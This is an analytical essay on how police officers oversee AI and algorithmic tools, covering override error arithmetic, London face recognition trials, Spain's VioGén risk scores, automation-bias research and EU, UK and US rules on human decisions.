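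Most of these rules cover only faces or other biometric data, so they wouldn't apply to the log reader that named the credit controller in the furniture case. Its output is easier to check than a face match because it identifies the entries that led to its conclusion. The detective can read the controller's messages and decide whether they give her reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. The log reader's conclusion gives her nothing more to show a court, so the arrest is justified only if the messages themselves provide those grounds.

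## What officers do when the machine disagrees with them

The log reader in the furniture case ranked the credit controller as the likely instigator, but the detective thinks the controller is innocent. If the detective acts on her own judgment, she may be correcting the software's mistake or discarding a good lead. Police forces often answer worries about AI by saying that an officer makes the final decision. How much protection that gives depends on whether officers can tell when the machine is wrong.

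### When an override helps

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether two photographs show the same person. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the officer overrides, and *f* the share of the machine's correct answers that she overrides as well. Overriding a wrong answer removes an error and overriding a right one adds an error, so the final error rate is

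*e* − *h*·*e* + *f*·(1 − *e*)

Overriding therefore reduces errors only if *h*·*e* is greater than *f*·(1 − *e*).

An officer who overrides the machine reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the officer catches 60% of its errors but also rejects 10% of its correct answers. She fixes six cases and gets nine others wrong, so only six of her 15 overrides are right and errors rise from 10 to 13.

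The condition gets stricter as the machine improves. If the officer still catches 60% of errors, this is how often she can reject a correct answer before she does more harm than good:

| Machine's error rate | Most correct answers she can reject |
|---|---|
| 30% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% |

This counts all errors equally, but police usually shouldn't. If the six errors she caught were false matches that would have led to arrests, and the nine she caused were lost leads, her overrides are worth it for anyone who thinks a wrongful arrest is more than one and a half times as bad as a lost lead. The condition also assumes there are only two possible answers. With a list of 20 suspects, an officer can reject one wrong suspect and pick another.

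Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, lowers *h*. Psychologists divide it into errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. People can also be too reluctant to trust a machine, which raises *f*. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Officers trained to distrust software may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

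### Live face recognition in London

Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes in unusual detail how officers judged a machine's output as it arrived. Fussey observed six trials of live face recognition between June 2018 and February 2019. When the system matched a passer-by to someone on a watchlist, officers in a control room, usually a van, compared the two pictures and decided whether to have the person stopped.

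| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Officers rejected 38% of the alerts, so they weren't simply obeying the software. But 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been misidentified.

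The rejections reduced errors if fewer than eight of the 16 rejected people were really on the watchlist. Nobody knows how many were, because the police let them walk past. The only evidence is slight and comes from the last trial, where officers on the street had handheld devices that showed the same alerts. By Fussey and Murray's account, these officers stopped four people whom the control room had rejected. (The table counts these as stops.) Three of the four were wrong matches, so the control room had been right about them. Judging from the log, though, the control room seems to have been too busy to deal with one of those three alerts at all.

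More worryingly, officers on the street often overruled a decision to leave someone alone, but never a decision to stop someone. A second human check does little to protect innocent passers-by if it can only add stops. When officers in the van disagreed, the policy was to intervene. They sometimes radioed a description before deciding whether to accept a match, and the team on the street tried to stop the person every time, even when the officers in the van later rejected the match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

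Officers also became more willing to reject alerts over the course of the trials. In the first two, they accepted all five alerts they had the staff to deal with, and all five were wrong. An officer at one of the early briefings had called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers first rejected an alert midway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. Over the last four trials, they rejected 16 of 37 alerts.

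The officers' doubts weren't always right. In Leicester Square, one officer left the van to stop a man while a colleague was concluding that the ages in the two pictures didn't match. The man was wanted, and this was the only correct stop of the day. Fussey and Murray warn against concluding that officers should act this quickly, because doing so on the day's other alerts would probably have led to a string of wrongful stops.

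These figures describe old software, and London police now use the technology on a larger scale. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against it, put the number of people scanned in the capital at over 3 million in a year. The Metropolitan Police's own report for that year counted 962 arrests and ten false alerts. If each arrest came from a separate alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. At that rate, if officers caught 60% of the false alerts but rejected more than about 0.6% of the true ones, they would make more mistakes than they prevented. Officers who still rejected 38% of alerts, as they did in 2018 and 2019, would miss hundreds of wanted people to avoid at most ten mistaken stops.

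### Risk scores in Spain

VioGén, the system Spanish police use in domestic violence cases, predicts what a known person may do next rather than identifying an unknown one. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version in use at the time, which had 35 indicators, each marked present or absent. The system weights and adds these, then places the case at one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the woman gets.

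A psychologist who has run VioGén since its early days called its formula a "simple algorithm", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, Martínez Garay (2025) considers VioGén outside the EU AI Act's strict definition of AI because it doesn't adapt once in use. VioGén is still useful evidence about officers, who had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it by January 2025, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

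A 2014 study found that officers left VioGén's score unchanged in about 95% of cases. Critics often quote this figure, but the ministry has since revised the questionnaire. In 2024, officials still gave the New York Times a figure of about 95%, as reported in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. They may have had newer data or may have been repeating the old number. Eticas at one point misstates the figure as 95% of officers rather than 95% of cases.

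### What a 95% acceptance rate shows

Eticas may be right to conclude that officers are delegating their agency to the system, but the acceptance rate can't establish this because it doesn't measure whether officers change the right scores. Suppose two police forces each handle 1,000 cases, the system's score is wrong in 50 of them, and both forces accept the score 95% of the time. One force changes exactly the 50 wrong scores and leaves no errors. The other changes 50 scores at random, correcting two or three errors and replacing correct scores with wrong ones in the other cases, so it ends up with about 95 wrong scores.

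VioGén's rules make the figure even harder to interpret. According to Eticas, an officer can raise the score but can't lower it. An officer who thinks a woman is in less danger than the system calculated has to leave the score unchanged, and the statistics count this as agreement.

The homicide figures are more troubling. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, the New York Times found that the system had rated 55 of the women (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. However, these two levels made up 87% to 94% of active cases between 2015 and 2021, according to official statistics that Eticas reproduces. The score was therefore informative, since the women who were killed were much more likely than others to have had a higher rating.

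Blaming automation bias for any of those 55 deaths would require showing that the officer had evidence of greater danger and deferred to the score anyway. Some officers may have done this. Others may have seen the same answers on the form and reached the same conclusion as the score, in which case a more independent-minded officer wouldn't have helped. Police protection also affects who survives, so the deaths alone don't measure the accuracy of the predictions.

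Spain announced an overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. It drops the lowest of the five risk levels (El Periódico de Ceuta, *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*). In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked for another review because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). "Low" now includes some women who would previously have been rated below it, so that proportion isn't comparable with older ones, and four cases are too few to judge the new version.

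### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

In experiments, unlike in the field studies, the researchers know the right answer in every case. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested fingerprint examiners in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. A fingerprint search returns a ranked list of candidates, as a face search does. The researchers gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists of 15 candidates each as part of their normal casework, and changed the position of the true match.

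The true match's position in the list affected how likely examiners were to miss it or call it inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, that person tended to be near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list.

In ordinary work, it is sensible for examiners to give more attention to the top of the list because the software usually puts the right person there, but this misleads them when the list is wrong. Shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores would remove the cue, though examiners would then have to spend as long on the fifteenth candidate as on the first.

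Lookalikes in a large database make the problem worse. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI searched for a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, and its software proposed 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Several FBI examiners then identified the print as his and confirmed one another's work. The bureau held him for two weeks, although the Spanish police had already told it that they disagreed.

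### How a machine's answer changes what people see

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision on the pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. The others saw no label.

The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. A computer's label had no more influence than a human's, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task. So part of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any earlier answer, including a colleague's.

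The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed their criterion, meaning how similar two faces had to look before they would call them a match. This weakens the case for the usual remedy of telling reviewers to look more carefully, because these reviewers were already looking. For the override condition, it means that a "match" label makes people less likely to reject both false matches and true ones. Whether that helps depends on how often the label is right.

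The volunteers were members of the public. Trained examiners are much better at matching faces, but Dror and colleagues' results suggest that the order in which information arrives can influence experts too.

### Combining judgements without showing them

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) got a much more encouraging result with a different arrangement. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, they gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen non-matching one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

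| Group or algorithm | Accuracy (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Super-recognisers (people with unusual natural ability) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

The researchers then averaged each examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores. The median accuracy of these pairings was 1.0, higher than for pairs of examiners. People and software make different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out.

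The examiners never saw the algorithm's answer, so they could not override it. This is the main difference from Howard and colleagues' experiment and from nearly all police practice, in which the officer looks at the machine's answer first. The date also matters, because the algorithms had gone from the level of students to that of the best examiners in two years and have improved a great deal since. Once the software is far better than the person, giving both equal weight makes the result worse.

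The same pattern appears well beyond policing. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better, presumably because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. This fits the override condition well. Most of these experiments predate current AI models, but better models would probably produce more cases in which adding a person reduces performance.

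So police forces should probably treat two kinds of check differently. An officer's check of the software's result, such as whether two faces match, will become less useful as the software improves. But it will remain just as useful for her to check evidence the software doesn't have, such as Jalil Richardson's time cards, which no improvement in face matching would have shown police.

### Officers and language models

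There is much less evidence about the tools police are now adopting, which summarise case files and propose conclusions in fluent prose. No published experiment seems to have measured how many known errors detectives catch in a language model's conclusions. In the best-known police trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 officers in one American department to write reports with or without an AI drafting tool. They found that the tool saved no significant time over 755 reports, but didn't test whether officers corrected its drafts.

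A closer test comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnoses scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

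A detective would in some ways be in a worse position than those doctors. A detective can check a face match by looking at two pictures, but would have to read the logs to check a summary of 300,000 log lines. Even the METR and Redwood researchers often deferred to their models for that reason.

### What makes officers better or worse at this

The order in which people see the answers has a large effect on how often they agree with the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task. Going first thus raises both *h* and *f*. It suits the detective in the furniture case, because she can read the controller's messages and note what they mean before she opens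 the log reader's ranking. If the two then disagree, she has a reason to reread the messages and a record of what she thought before she saw the ranking. Going first would suit live face recognition less well, because police have only seconds to decide and the software is now very accurate.

A confidence score can help if officers know what it means. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends that systems show one. For the last four London trials, Fussey and Murray list the similarity score behind each alert. All six stops with a score above 0.60 were correct, but only two of the 11 at 0.60 or below were. If officers had ignored alerts at 0.60 or below, they would have avoided nine mistaken stops but missed two wanted people. But such a rule is easy to find afterwards in 17 cases, and it might not have worked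 in the next trial. The handheld devices showed street officers possible matches even below the official threshold of 0.55.

Time pressure makes it harder to use any of this. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer ran after a man himself with very little thought. It was the wrong man, and a later review found important differences between the two pictures that the officer could have seen with more time. Workload may have the same effect. Eticas relays an observation that Spanish officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic made them busier, but gives no figures.

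Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's bad advice. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The original paper, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports that the least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

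The kind of experience also matters. Brandner and Louban (2024), in *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, drew on interviews with German police and found that investigators often don't understand how the systems work, while the data analysts who do understand them don't know enough about the case to judge what a result means. Each group can spot errors that the other can't. They currently combine their knowledge by asking each other many questions, which is slow but may be the most useful form of oversight they have.

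Finally, an officer has to consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. If she overrides a correct score, she has only her own judgement to point to, and can't say that she followed procedure, as she could if she had accepted a wrong one. Requiring a written reason for every override gives her another incentive to accept the score, because only overriding it involves paperwork.

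Accountability can also help the officer. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they knew they would be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A police force could apply this by asking officers for a short reason whether they accept or override the machine's conclusion, or by auditing a random sample of acceptances as strictly as it audits overrides. It should avoid asking only officers who disagree with the machine to explain themselves.

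### From the laboratory to an arrest

Laboratory studies probably overstate how often officers would catch a good system's errors. Experimenters with only a few dozen participants need many errors to measure how people respond, so the machine is often wrong in a quarter or half of cases. A system used in police work may be wrong in only one case in 100, and people are bad at noticing rare things. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, found that people comparing faces with identity photographs missed a much larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were uncommon.

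Other differences favour the officer. A volunteer has to answer from two pictures, but a detective can postpone the decision and look for other evidence. The experiments measure only whether people recognise an error by looking at the machine's output. A volunteer also has nothing at stake, whereas real consequences might make an officer more careful about an arrest or, if a child is missing, more willing to act on a doubtful match. No laboratory task has measured which effect is larger.

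In the field, the police usually learn whether a match was right only if they act on it. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screening, so their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and record how often screeners notice them. A police force could likewise add known true and known false matches to the casework sent to its face examiners, and record how often they reject the true ones and accept the false ones. This would measure both *h* and *f* for the force's own staff and software, but someone would have to remove the test matches before an officer made an arrest based on one.

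## Who has the last word: legal rules and the arguments for them

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on this subject without measuring how well officers catch a machine's errors. Some rules require a person to make the decision, some require only that a person can intervene, and some require the police only to tell someone that they used a machine. A police force that promises a "human in the loop" could mean any of these.

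### EU rules that already apply

The oldest EU rule for police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 law on how police and prosecutors handle personal data. It requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A member state can pass a law that allows exceptions, but that law must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention. An arrest has an adverse legal effect, so a human must decide unless such a law exists.

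The word "solely" is difficult to apply, because an officer who clicks "confirm" on every name the software produces has technically taken each decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency supplied only a score and a bank decided whether to lend, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The court was applying the EU's general data protection law, whose wording is close to Article 11's, so its reasoning might extend to the police.

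Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the authority to treat the system as if it were making the decisions. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS doesn't report how often they did so or how often the rating was wrong, so the example shows that the tool influenced decisions but not that it caused harm. *When is a decision automated?* makes a related criticism, contrasting the legal categories on which protection depends, such as "solely automated", with how authorities actually use these systems.

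The court has been stricter about airline passenger data, which EU police search for possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it held that a person must review each match before the authorities act against a passenger. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, such reviews had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some police uses of AI, and the two bans most relevant here have applied since 2 February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out both. Under one, police can't use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. This ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on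 objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The log reader in the furniture case is probably allowed because it works from messages about a theft that has already happened.

The other prohibits live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must have passed a law permitting such use, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected. Even when the use is authorised, no one may make a decision that harms a person legally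 based on a match alone.

### EU rules postponed to December 2027

The AI Act's more detailed oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems and were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

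Police can keep using older systems for longer without following the oversight rules. If a model was on the market before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling copies of it. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A force that buys an existing face recognition system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply.

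Article 14 sets out what oversight means. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires vendors to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

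Article 26 requires the police force to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules guarantee that a human can intervene, but they don't require anyone to examine every output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Finding out whether officers press a stop button at the right times takes an experiment, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

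Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to a recital in the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, the reason for this rule is the consequences of an incorrect match, and one of the two people can be the system's operator. But Article 14 lets EU or national law exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where the legislature considers the requirement disproportionate. Police are among those most likely to arrest someone because of a match, so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

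Article 26 also requires police to ask a court or an administrative authority for permission within 48 hours when they search recorded images for a suspect or a convicted person. It exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. Identifying an unknown thief from a shop's security video would probably fall under this exception, and searches of that kind led to most of the known American wrongful arrests.

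Some investigative tools may fall outside the high-risk category. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The vendor makes this judgement before selling the system. The log reader names a likely instigator, so a vendor's claim that it merely sorts entries for a detective would be hard to believe.

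### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK used to have much the same rule as Article 11. Police couldn't take a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO has marked the page as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

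That Act reversed the default when its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Data protection law now generally lets police automate a significant decision, but they must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restriction still applies to sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A fully automated decision based on a face match therefore still needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis.

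Police can leave out the safeguards if, for example, providing them would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In a secret investigation, a human may therefore review the automated decision only after it has taken effect.

A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Ministers can define "meaningful" further by regulation, so they could raise or lower the standard without a new Act of Parliament.

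Software still can't arrest anyone, because the Act didn't affect who can make an arrest. The change matters more for decisions that no other law reserves to an officer, such as whether to place a warning marker on someone's record.

### The United States

No general federal law gives Americans a right to have a human make police decisions about them. The main federal policy is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes several uses in law enforcement. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The memorandum covers agencies such as the FBI, but most American policing is state or local.

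State laws vary widely. A 2025 Virginia statute requires a human to make decisions on pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing and parole, but it doesn't mention searches or arrests. Washington State requires important decisions based on face recognition to get "meaningful human review" from trained people with the authority to change them. Since January 2026, California has required police reports to disclose any use of AI to write them. The officer has to sign the report to confirm that she has reviewed it and that the facts are correct, and the force has to keep the first draft.

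| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A human decides, unless a law allows automation with a right to human intervention | In force |
| EU, AI Act, Article 5 (live face recognition) | A court or independent authority permits the use; no harmful decision on the output alone | In force since February 2025 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 14 | A human can intervene; two people confirm a biometric match, unless the law exempts police | From December 2027; by August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities |
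| UK, sensitive data | A human is meaningfully involved, unless the person consents or a law allows automation | In force |
| UK, other data | Police inform the person, who can ask a human to intervene | In force, with exceptions for investigations |
| US, M-25-21 | A human can intervene | Federal agencies only; waivers possible |
| Virginia | A human decides, from pretrial detention to parole | In force |
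| Washington State | A human reviews the decision and can change it | In force, for face recognition |
| California | Police disclose the use of AI; an officer vouches for the report | In force, for police reports |

### Why a person should decide

One argument for human authority is that the police owe a suspect reasons. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member state, requires the police to tell people promptly why they have been arrested. A suspect who is told only that the software ranked her first has nothing to answer. If the detective instead cites a message that a credit controller sent about getting the money "whatever it takes", she can explain what she meant.

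This argument doesn't depend on people judging better than machines, so it will still hold as the software improves. But it may not require much of the human either. The log reader can already identify the messages it relied on, and an officer can give a fluent reason that she thought of afterwards. The suspect needs evidence he can dispute and somebody with the power to change the decision when he does, and an officer who only reads out a score provides neither.

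Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument for human judgement that doesn't depend on accuracy. They expect the claim that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as the technology improves. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be on trial herself, but software can't be put in that position.

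Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument seems weaker for police work. Officers are professionals who use their powers every day and are seldom subject to them, although in principle another officer could arrest them. An innocent suspect may also care more about avoiding a wrongful arrest than about whether the decision-maker could have been in his place. If software made half as many mistakes as detectives, he would have good reason to prefer it. The argument is more convincing for questions such as whether someone acted dishonestly, which in England depends partly on the standards of ordinary people.

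An officer can also be held accountable for her decision. A court can question her under oath, and her force can discipline her. English law makes the arresting officer personally responsible. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that a superior's order to arrest someone doesn't by itself give a constable reasonable grounds for suspicion. She needs some information that supports the suspicion. An instruction from a program can hardly be enough by itself either.

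Someone can be accountable for a decision they didn't make. A chief constable, for example, could answer for a system that her force chose and tested. And a named officer who lacks the time or information to disagree with it may just be someone convenient to blame.

### When a human veto does harm

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined several possible justifications for such a right: accuracy, the subject's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on other people. He concluded that none supports a general right. Human decisions can also be inaccurate, badly explained and biased. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A person could enforce that right in court if the system were inaccurate or discriminatory.

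The best-known evidence that machines can decide better than judges concerns whether to release suspects on bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York City, where judges were supposed to consider whether a defendant would return to court. They trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated its decisions. It could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

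These figures come from a simulation, and nobody can observe whether a defendant the judge jailed would have returned to court. The researchers addressed this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who received similar cases. Even so, such a large advantage makes an automatic human veto hard to defend. When a judge overrules a correct recommendation to release, the defendant stays in jail because of a rule meant to protect him.

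A missed court date is easy to record, though, so researchers can measure who predicts it better. Much of a detective's work can't be measured this way. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable. He still argues, following Reuben Binns, that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Deciding whether the credit controller's message was an order to steal requires that kind of analysis, but the detective should normally defer to a reliable log on whether she sent it at 9:14.

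### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green doesn't want machines to make the decisions, but he thinks rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. Others stress that the human is free not to follow the algorithm's advice, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human input.

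He points to research suggesting that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies nevertheless make the algorithm acceptable, because an agency challenged over the algorithm's errors can reply that a human makes the final decision. In his view, this gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the employee at the screen.

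The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016) fits this description. The defendant objected to a risk score called COMPAS, whose vendor kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The court thus relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify using a tool that neither the judge nor the defendant could examine.

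Courts don't always accept a human check as a sufficient safeguard. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police argued that two people, including an officer, looked at each live face recognition match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that this wasn't enough to meet the force's equality duty, and that the force should have tried to find out whether the software was biased. It added that humans also make mistakes, particularly in identifying people.

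Green's claim about human ability also looks too general. Reviewers of airline passenger matches rejected at least five in six, and police in West Fargo refused to seek charges against Angela Lipps based on the same match that Fargo police acted on. A law could require reviewers to check evidence that the software didn't have, instead of requiring only that a human be involved.

The legitimising effect of human oversight is also hard to measure. Green shows that lawmakers rely on oversight to justify algorithms, but to prove that it leads agencies to adopt bad systems, we would need to know which systems they would have rejected without it. Some police forces might have bought the same software anyway and checked it less.

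Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and give evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval. Green would have the agency reject an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human in charge.

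This is a better test than whether a person clicks "confirm", but public approval can also legitimise a bad system. Voters may be most willing to accept errors that fall on people they already distrust. Vendors also update their models often, and a public review of every update would be slow. Nor can institutional oversight replace decisions in individual cases. A council may approve the log reader, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the credit controller.

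### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Police could settle disagreements between an investigator and a machine in at least four ways:

- **The human decides.** The detective considers the machine's answer and does what she thinks right.
- **The machine's doubt blocks action.** The detective can't act against someone whom the machine has cleared.
- **Both must agree.** Nobody acts unless the detective and the machine both accuse the person.
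- **A third person decides.** A supervisor or a judge settles the matter when the two disagree.

If the machine reaches no conclusion, the detective can go ahead under a rule that lets the machine block the detective, but not under a rule that requires both to agree. Otherwise the two rules have the same result.

Suppose the software accuses 5% of the innocent people it examines and 80% of the guilty, while the detective accuses 10% of the innocent and 70% of the guilty. If their errors are independent, the two will agree in accusing only 0.5% of the innocent (0.05 × 0.10), but also only 56% of the guilty (0.80 × 0.70).

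The other rules need further assumptions. Suppose the software clears 60% of innocent people and 5% of guilty ones, and gives no result for anyone else it doesn't accuse. Suppose also that the third person, when deciding a disagreement, is exactly as good as the detective.

| Rule | Innocent people accused | Guilty people accused |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, for comparison | 5% | 80% |
| The human decides, ignoring the software | 10% | 70% |
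| The machine's doubt blocks action | 4% | 66.5% |
| Both must agree | 0.5% | 56% |
| A third person decides | 1.9% | 82.6% |

The difference is large when few of the people examined are guilty. If police examine 1,000 people and ten are guilty, a detective working alone would accuse seven of the ten and 99 innocent people. Requiring agreement reduces this to about six guilty people and five innocent ones.

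The benefit of requiring the detective and the software to agree depends on their errors being independent. If the detective wrongly accuses every innocent person the software does, both still accuse 5% of the innocent. If their correct accusations also overlap as much as possible, they agree on 70% of the guilty, which is worse than using the software alone. Their errors will tend to coincide when both mistake the same lookalike for the culprit, or when the detective sees the software's answer before forming her own view.

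The figures for a third person are probably too optimistic, because he gets only the disputed cases, which are likely to be the hardest. If he does no better than a coin toss, 7.5% of innocent people and 75% of guilty people end up accused, which is the average of the detective's and the software's rates. He would also have many cases to decide, since the two disagree about 14% of the innocent and 38% of the guilty.

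### A search, an arrest and a release

Suppose the detective suspects the credit controller but the log reader has cleared her, the reverse of what happened in the furniture case.

| Rule | Search of her home | Arrest | Release after arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human decides | The detective applies for a warrant | The detective may arrest her, if the grounds are reasonable | An officer may keep holding her, if the law allows |
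| The machine's doubt blocks action | No application | No arrest | She goes home |
| Both must agree | No application | No arrest | It depends whether they must agree to hold her or to free her |
| A third person decides | A magistrate decides | A supervisor decides | A custody officer or a court decides |

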